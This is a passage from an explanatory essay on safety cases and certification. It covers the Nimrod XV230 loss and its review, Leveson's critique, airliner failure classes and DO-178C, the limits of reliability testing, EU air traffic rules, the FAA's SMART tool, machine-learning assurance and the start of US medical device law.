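The sub-claims give a worst case of 500 × 5% × 30%, or 7.5 late treatments a year, which is just under the limit of eight. The measured rates give 500 × 4% × 25%, or five. The sub-claims use higher rates than those measured because a measured rate can fall below the true rate by chance. With 80 misses in 2,000 scans, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3.2% to just under 5%. If the maker had tested only 500 scans and missed 20, the measured rate would have been the same, but the interval would have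 reached 6% and the evidence would not have supported the 5% sub-claim.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: deterministic, such as a formal proof; probabilistic; and qualitative, such as an appeal to staff experience. Other things being equal, they prefer them in that order. Both sub-claims here rest on probabilistic arguments, because nobody can prove that a machine-learned detector will recognise every stroke. The hospital could strengthen its case by adding a simple timer that moves any scan to the front of the queue after 40 minutes. Engineers could check the timer's logic exhaustively, although the hospital would still have to show that a radiologist was available to read the scan.

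### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer's job is to look for flaws in the argument. The strategy is a natural place to start, because covering every identified hazard proves nothing about the ones the workshop overlooked. For example, if the software looks only for strokes, the scan of a patient bleeding inside the skull after a fall may wait behind the flagged ones. That patient also needs a doctor quickly, but the fragment covers only harm to stroke patients. The workshop may also have overlooked what happens when the network fails at night and radiologists assume that no flags means no urgent scans.

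Accurate evidence can still have little bearing on the claim. If the maker ran its test on version 3.0, for example, the 4% miss rate describes a different system from the one the hospital plans to use, and somebody has to show that the difference does not matter.

The assumption about waiting times is weaker than it looks. In eight weeks the hospital would see about 77 stroke patients and the software would miss about three of their strokes, too few to show how long such scans usually wait. The assumption may also be wrong, because ward doctors may phone the radiologist about a patient who is obviously very ill, but not about patients whose strokes barely show on a scan, who may have milder symptoms. If half of the scans with missed strokes waited too long, rather than a quarter, ten patients a year would get late treatment and the top claim would be false.

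Missing counter-evidence is the hardest fault to find. Suppose another hospital tried the software, found that it missed 11% of strokes and stopped using it, but the maker left this out. Every line of the fragment could still be true. Reviewers can't discover the omission from the document alone, so they need to ask for the results of every trial, including abandoned ones, and talk to people who have used the software.

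### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor followed 11 minutes later. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and the aircraft exploded soon afterwards, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not fight the fire because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

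The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and entered a compartment containing a very hot air duct. Engineers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the original duct in about 1969, an extra cooling system fed by hot air in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, there was at least an even chance that no component had failed, since the valve and the duct were both working as designed. An analysis of how the parts affected each other could have exposed this hazard, but testing them one by one would not have.

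Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was complete by 2005, at a cost of about £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority lists several places where the safety case departed from the real aircraft:

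| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
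| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors quickly. But according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, took part in preparing the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible only from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

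The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the errors got through. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much remained open, and gave the impression that it had finished the work properly. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave thought that a hot duct bursting on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

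Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Cost cutting and reorganisation made this worse. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for aircraft. Senior people in the Nimrod team gave the safety case less attention than it needed, partly because they were busy making savings. Haddon-Cave did not accept these pressures as an excuse, but he counted them as a significant cause of the loss.

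On paper, the Nimrod's safety arrangements had much of what a sound regime requires, including a duty to produce a safety case, an argument, evidence and an independent adviser. But the adviser, QinetiQ, approved the case without examining it, so its approval provided no assurance.

### What changed after the review

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he still described as "invaluable" in 2017, but to bring the work back in-house, cut the paperwork and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He said each type of aircraft should have one concise case, backed by one register of risks, for its whole life. He also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He summed up his advice in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and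 document-lite.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, by his own count in a later speech, UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, and the government accepted almost all of them. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator in April 2010. The new name did not last, as the authority's manual refers to an "Air System Safety Case". Haddon-Cave had also wanted the regulator to own each case, but under the manual, the case for an aircraft in service belongs to the person who answers for the risks of operating it. This is probably an improvement, since a regulator that owned the case would be judging its own work.

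The authority acknowledges in the same manual that, even after the reforms, safety cases were too often collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it. Some of the complaints predated the Nimrod case. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard similar evidence after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. Witnesses told him that outside consultants had written safety cases and that auditors had followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the railway. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems and another on the lessons of Nimrod.

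### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault, as well as careless use of it. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe", she writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, "whether it is or not." Her reason is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe or want to show, and to interpret evidence in that light. Engineers whose goal is to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is safe. She concludes that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety.

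The Nimrod case fits this description well, but Leveson overstates what it shows. She says the investigators put the primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed old design flaws, years of cuts and reorganisation, and the poor work of named organisations, and he thought a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Still, the objection doesn't depend on Nimrod. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

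Leveson prefers to start from the losses people want to avoid and search for ways the system could cause them, including accidents in which every component works correctly. She reports that one such analysis of a new American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile inadvertently that deployment and testing stopped for six months. Although this is her own account of a method she developed, it suggests that engineers find more problems when they look for ways a system could fail. It isn't an argument against safety cases themselves, because a company can carry out the same search and use the results in its safety case.

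### Independent challenge and recorded doubts

The usual reply is that someone else should supply the scepticism the writer lacks. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime while working for HSE between 1991 and 2001, so he has a stake in the matter, as Leveson does in her own method. Nimrod shows that such challenge works only if the challenger has enough time, skill and independence to do the work, as well as the authority to refuse.

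The challenger may also come to share the writer's point of view after reading a long and confident argument. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, argued that a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because developers follow the steps and do not select what to show the regulator. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), another safety researcher, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. Neither settled the matter. Prescribed steps make it harder to leave out an unwelcome test, but an engineer who follows a prescribed hazard analysis must still decide which failures are believable, and can dismiss the inconvenient ones.

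Another reply is to change what the writer has to show. In his speech, Haddon-Cave reports advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that the top claim should be "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and that the case should identify where more work is necessary. This makes it acceptable to admit a weakness, but it may not change much if a company's permission to operate still depends on a favourable conclusion.

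In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further and propose that writers record "defeaters" in the argument itself. These are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. One defeater for the stroke software would be that scans of strokes it misses wait longer than other unflagged scans. The writer must then refute the defeater with argument and evidence, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the defeater as a remaining doubt and explain why it is too small to affect the decision. The aim is a case in which no known, credible doubt would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also want each set of sub-claims to imply the claim above it as strictly as possible, so that a gap in the reasoning shows up as a missing sub-claim.

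They want writers to ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose that the maker tests the stroke software on only 50 stroke scans and passes it if it misses four or fewer. Software with a true miss rate of 4% would pass about 95% of the time, but software with a 10% miss rate would still pass about 43% of the time. A pass is therefore only about twice as likely for the good software as for the bad, and should not persuade anyone who had serious doubts. A writer looking only for support might put "passed clinical test" in the evidence box without checking how easily bad software could pass.

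Recording doubts does not force anyone to deal with them. On the Nimrod, the fatal hazard was in the records, marked "Open", and the people responsible signed off the work anyway. A writer can also list trivial defeaters, refute them all and appear thorough. The method therefore needs a reviewer who can add doubts and withhold approval until somebody resolves them.

### Whether safety cases work

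Very little research has tested whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson says there is almost no evidence, and Wilkinson agrees that rigorous studies are few. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are mostly sympathetic to the method, note that its supporters have claimed many benefits and that some objections are credible, including the risk of confirmation bias. They reject other objections as false, such as the claim that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that little is known even about what safety experts think of safety cases.

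In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues read three real safety arguments, from nuclear waste disposal and air traffic management, and found fallacies in them. Their list of typical fallacies includes omitting key evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Three arguments are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad. But the finding shows that errors of logic can survive in published safety arguments that experts prepared with some care.

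Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers up to the top claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and found that they could give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported a method with a worked example whose answer looked reasonable, not with an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Such a calculation can go wrong if, for example, it averages the confidence in each sub-claim. Nine sub-claims with 95% confidence and one with 10% would average 86.5%, even if the last one concerned the hazard most likely to kill people. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend these methods for deciding whether to put a critical system into use until further research has validated them.

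NASA also sponsored work on the more basic question of what it would mean for an assurance case to "work". For a 2017 report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. Separating the benefits helps researchers decide what to measure, since a safety case might organise information well without preventing accidents, or prevent accidents at an unreasonable cost. But most of the material is experience and opinion, with no comparison between similar projects that did and did not use safety cases.

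The offshore industry has the longest experience to draw on, but its evidence is not much better. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the safety case regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before preparing a safety case. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so it shows mainly that people in the industry found the exercise useful.

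Claims about offshore accidents conflict. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) states that recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after the safety case regime began. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson claims almost the opposite, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source for this and that the published North Sea data do not support it. But the series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so it cannot be used to compare the periods before and after. Records of minor injuries don't help much either, because they correlate poorly with the risk of a major fire or explosion.

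Even perfect records of major disasters would prove little about whether safety cases work. Suppose that, before safety cases, a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened once every 25 years on average. If the 1992 regulations had changed nothing, there would still be about a one in four chance of no such disaster in the 34 years since.

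## Aviation: what must be shown before an aircraft or air traffic system is used

Airliner makers show a regulator that each system on the aircraft meets a list of requirements, usually by following industry standards that the regulator already accepts. They seldom write one overall safety argument like the one an oil platform operator must submit. In air traffic control, however, European law requires providers to produce a safety argument whenever they change their equipment, procedures or staffing.

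For large passenger aircraft, the central American requirement on systems is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its safety criteria date from 1970, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised them in a 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a very similar requirement, CS 25.1309. A manufacturer that wants approval from both agencies normally has to satisfy both texts, so the 2024 rule moved the FAA's wording closer to EASA's.

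### Sorting failures by severity

Engineers developing a system that lands an airliner automatically in fog begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list each of the system's functions and ask what would happen, in each phase of flight, if that function stopped or went wrong. The resulting "failure conditions" describe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which part broke. If the system switches itself off with a clear warning while the aircraft is still high, the pilots can climb away and land somewhere else. If it flies the aircraft into the ground beside the runway without warning, most of the people on board may die.

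The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on complying with section 25.1309, divides failure conditions into five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
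| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

For the three most severe classes, the words in the third column come from section 25.1309 and the numbers come from the guidance. The section also forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe. The maker must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

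The regime sets no limit on how often failures in the lowest class may happen. Suppose the seat-back screens respond to spoken commands but recognize some accents poorly. Passengers may find this insulting, but under section 25.1309 it would count as an inconvenience, which puts it in this class. The maker would only have to show that the screens can't start a fire, give anybody a shock or disturb the systems that keep the aircraft safe.

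### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That gave an allowance of one in 10 million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every possible failure to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

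10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody had counted the 100 conditions. If a modern airliner has 300, and each one only just meets its target, the total risk is three times the original allowance. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion target because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, and does not regard it as a goal for the accident rate. It also accepts a calculated result up to three times the target as "on the order of" one in a billion. Meeting the target isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The target is thus a rough convention that became useful because regulators and manufacturers applied it consistently for half a century, alongside rules about design.

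### From the target to the design

The engineers must now show that their landing system meets the target. Suppose the system has two computers that each work out the aircraft's height, and it disconnects if they disagree. The danger is that both give the same wrong height at once. If each computer is wrong in one flight hour out of 100,000, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰), which is ten times better than the target.

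The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose both computers share a power supply, and a fault in it corrupts both heights once every 10 million hours. The design would then miss the target by a factor of 100 and break the rule against single failures. Much of the work in a safety assessment is therefore looking for shared causes, such as wiring that runs through the same part of the fuselage or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both units.

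Hidden failures cause a similar problem. If one computer's warning circuit breaks without anyone noticing, the aircraft may fly for months with less protection than the calculation assumes. The 2024 revision makes applicants limit the danger from pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. One method the FAA accepts is to multiply the failure rate by the time the failure can stay hidden, and keep the result below 1 in 1,000. If the circuit fails once in 100,000 hours, a person or an automatic test must check it at least every 100 hours. Where safety depends on such a check, the maker must include it in the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions, so the original approval covers some of the follow-up in service.

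A software error is harder to deal with. Both computers probably run the same program, so the error would make both wrong at once. It is present from the first flight, unlike a crack that develops through wear, and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The engineers have no credible failure rate to put into the calculation, so they use a design assurance level instead.

### Design assurance levels

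A design assurance level determines how thoroughly a company must develop and check part of a system. The levels run from A, for parts that could cause a catastrophe, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). Three industry documents cover most of the work:

- ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how to assign levels.
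- ARP4761A, also from SAE, describes methods of safety assessment, such as fault trees, which trace a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it.
- DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. Most concern the links between documents, code and tests. At the higher levels, the company must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line to a requirement, so that it can find missing code and code that serves no requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

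The company must also measure how much of the code its tests exercise. Suppose the program contains the instruction "disconnect if the two heights differ and the aircraft is below 500 feet". At level C, one test that reaches the disconnection would be enough. Level B also requires a test in which the disconnection does not happen. Level A requires evidence that each condition matters by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. These three tests would show if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", a mistake the single level C test would miss.

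### What the law requires and what makers do anyway

Some of these steps are legal duties, while others are voluntary in form:

| Step | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Show compliance before receiving a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design | Required by law |
| Carry out a system safety assessment | Required by law |
| Prevent catastrophes from single failures and make the rest extremely improbable | Required by law |
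| Use one in a billion as the figure for "extremely improbable" | Guidance |
| Follow ARP4754B and ARP4761A | Accepted method |
| Meet the objectives of DO-178C | Accepted method |

The FAA says that using its guidance is voluntary and that it will consider other methods. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), published in June, likewise describes its contents as recommendations, not regulatory requirements. Europe relies even more on documents without direct legal force, since CS 25.1309 is itself a specification that becomes binding on a manufacturer when EASA includes it in the certification basis for a particular aircraft.

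In practice, hardly any maker of airliners departs from these standards. A company with its own method would have to persuade the regulator, without any precedent, that the method was as good as DO-178C, while a multibillion-dollar aircraft awaited approval. Its suppliers, engineers and software tools are also set up for the usual standards.

The regulator therefore spends most of its effort checking compliance. A reviewer of the landing software asks whether the plans cover the objectives, whether the tests trace to requirements, and how the company handled the problems it left open. The company does not normally have to explain why meeting 71 objectives makes this program safe enough. The committee that wrote the standard settled that question in general terms years earlier, as the drafters of prescriptive rules do. This makes it easier for reviewers to compare projects.

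This approach works badly when an early judgement is wrong, as on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this rating allowed the design to rely on one sensor. False sensor readings then activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own staff. Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the 2024 guidance accordingly puts more weight on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, so the classification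 depends heavily on judgement.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

It would be simpler to ignore how a company wrote its software and just test the result, but no company could test for long enough. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To have 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the testers need a failure-free run so long that a system right at the limit would have only a 1% chance of achieving it:

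t = −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

This is about 525,000 years of flying for one aircraft, or 525 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the system failed once during the test, the total would rise to about 6.6 billion hours. If engineers then corrected the fault, they would have a different program and would strictly have to start the test again. The figure of 300 million miles for automated cars comes from the same formula.

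In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, but Butler and Finelli showed that this also needs far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet the target if their failures were independent. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring reliability directly.

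In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that an assessor who starts with almost no information should give a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failure only about an even chance of surviving the next 10,000. An assessor who expects a billion hours without failure must therefore have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for those reasons in good engineering practice, experience with similar products and combinations of evidence. They concluded that all of these help, but not enough to validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

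The process evidence that DO-178C calls for can show that the company tested every requirement, that the program on the aircraft is the one it tested, and that competent people looked for known types of mistake. These checks make serious errors less likely, but nobody knows by how much, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. Process evidence also cannot prove that the requirements were right. On the 737 MAX, for example, the software correctly followed a flawed specification.

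The service record is better evidence. Airliners that depend on level A software have flown hundreds of millions of hours with very few accidents caused by programming errors. But those hours came after approval, and makers changed the software many times during that period. Regulators approve a new program largely because similar methods have worked before.

### Air traffic changes and the duty to argue

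The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) applies to organisations that provide air traffic services. Its duties cover changes to a "functional system", meaning the equipment, procedures and people that together perform a task, such as keeping aircraft apart. They also cover security weaknesses, but only those that affect safety.

An air traffic provider must notify the national authority before making a change. CANSO and EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019) reproduces the wording of this duty. It is a set of slides from a workshop held by the air traffic providers' trade body and the European organisation for air traffic management. On request, the provider must also supply information so that the authority can "decide whether or not to review the argument for the change". On the recommended notification form, the provider states who is in charge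 of the assurance case.

Point ATS.OR.205 of the regulation in effect requires the provider to produce something very like a safety case. The provider must carry out a safety assessment and give assurance, with sufficient confidence, through a complete, documented and valid argument. The argument must show that the safety criteria for the change are valid, and that the system will meet them and continue to meet them.

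Suppose a control centre wants a tool that warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The provider would have to argue that controllers notice the warnings in time, that false alarms don't lead them to ignore real ones, and that they can still separate traffic if the tool stops working. It would also have to explain why its criteria were suitable, since the regulation, unlike older rules, does not prescribe a scheme of severity classes. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) contains an accepted method of software assurance, but showing that the supplier followed a software standard would support only part of the argument.

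The authority reviews only some arguments. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1315/2007* (2007), since repealed, required it to review a change if a hazard fell into one of the two most severe classes or if the change needed new aviation standards. Authorities now decide case by case, based on how serious the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the argument is likely to be. The provider must have a valid argument on file for every change, and if the authority chooses to review a change, the provider cannot put it into service until the authority approves the argument. The European Commission also made authorities approve the procedures that providers use to manage changes, which gives authorities some control over the changes they don't review.

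A dispute in the United States shows why the order of events matters. The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control. On 21 September 2026, it introduced SMART in the Washington area. This AI-supported tool combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend schedules. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that 23 members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office in October to review the tool because they worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Seven weeks after introducing SMART, the FAA extended it to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres.

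On 24 November, two weeks after the national rollout, 24 House Democrats asked the FAA for the data it had used to validate SMART and for its plans for an outage (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They wrote that they had received no substantive information proving proper validation. The FAA may still have had such evidence, and it points out that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. But a European provider making a comparable change to its functional system would have had to notify an authority and complete its argument before using the tool, and the authority could have asked to see the argument.

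### What machine learning breaks

Design assurance for software assumes that people write down what a program should do and then write code that does it. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image is instead trained on many labelled images. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes how this affects the usual assurance evidence.

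With a neural network, the first thing lost is the ability to trace each requirement to the part of the system that implements it. A requirement might say that the system must find a wet runway at dusk, but no engineer can point to the weights that implement it or explain why a particular weight has its value. Much of the real specification is in the training images. If none of them shows a runway partly covered by snow, nobody has decided what the network should do in that case, but it will still produce an output.

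Measuring test coverage also becomes pointless for a neural network. In a conventional program, the measurements show which branches the tests missed. A neural network performs essentially the same calculations on every image, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other images. Engineers usually train the network on powerful machines and then convert it for a much smaller onboard computer. This adds another risk, because the conversion can slightly change the network's answers.

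Once its weights are fixed, such a network can respond as consistently as any other program. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which inputs it will get wrong.

### How learning assurance tries to repair it

Learning assurance extends design assurance to data and training. EASA defines it as the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs.

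The runway detector's developers would first define the conditions in which it has to work, including the types of runway, weather, light and distance. They would then set requirements for the data, such as how many images of wet runways at dusk they need and how accurate the labels must be, and check that the data meets them. They would train the network on part of the data and keep a separate part untouched until the final test. They would also estimate how far performance might drop on new images, and test whether small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, change the detector's output. After converting the network for the onboard computer, they would check that it still behaved as it did before. Engineers draw this sequence as a W, with one V for developing and verifying the model and another for building it into the aircraft's systems.

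This restores a kind of traceability. If investigators find that the detector misses snowy runways, they can trace the error back through the model version and the training run to the data, even though there is no faulty line of code to find. They may discover that the data contained hardly any snow.

To show with 99% confidence that a runway detector misses fewer than one runway in 10,000, its developers would need about 46,000 test images without a single miss. For a target of one in a billion, they would need about 4.6 billion. The images must also resemble those the aircraft will meet in service and be independent of each other. Ten thousand frames from one approach to one airport aren't independent, because they repeat nearly the same test.

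Regulators have responded by keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept it only below levels A and B, and only if developers train the model on labelled data before installation and it does not keep learning in flight. The maker can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

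Level C corresponds to major failures, with a target of one failure in 100,000 hours. The formula then gives 460,000 failure-free hours, which 100 simulators running continuously could complete in a little over six months. At this level, testing alone could in principle come close to supporting the claim if the simulators were realistic.

### The unfinished standard and the FAA's approach

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out the gaps the committee found in existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA that August, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and says the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee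 missed that date. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service, up to level C. A maker can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. SAE International and EUROCAE also left out information security and human factors, such as whether pilots come to rely too much on a system, and gave these subjects to separate groups. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

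The two regulators disagree about what the standard should achieve. EASA has mainly worried that the standard will come too late to support EASA's own rules on AI trustworthiness, which also include levels of AI and an ethics-based assessment. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error, how much small changes in the input alter its output, and whether the data cover every valid input, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. This would be a notable change from conventional software, where regulators rely on the development process because they cannot measure reliability directly.

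In the meantime, the FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant, project by project, and records the agreement in an "issue paper". One early case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a much heavier calculation. Collins chose a function at level D, which means bad advice would have only minor effects, and the pilot makes the decision. It described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved the proposed method of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that the existing process can handle machine learning. However, Cofer works for Collins, and approval of a function chosen for its low risk is weak evidence that the process can handle one that steers the aircraft.

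There is no sign yet of more general American rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, the agency had no draft certification policy of any kind out for public comment on 28 September 2026, although it may have been preparing some internally.

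## Medicine: what must be shown for devices and for hospital software

The legal test for safety in medicine includes the benefit to patients, so medical regulators accept much more danger than aviation regulators do if patients gain enough in return. A surgeon may implant an artificial heart valve even if 2% of patients die from the operation, because many more would die without it. An aircraft maker can't use a landing system's benefits to justify more danger, because the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours stays the same however many passengers the system helps land in fog.

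American and European law apply this test to medical devices, which include software if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Hospitals also depend on software that may not count as a device, such as record systems and appointment lists. England has safety standards that cover this software too, but hospitals follow them far less consistently than makers follow device law.

### Three routes to the American market

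Since 1976, US law has required "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the test. Under its regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

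The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Other devices usually reach the market by one of three routes:

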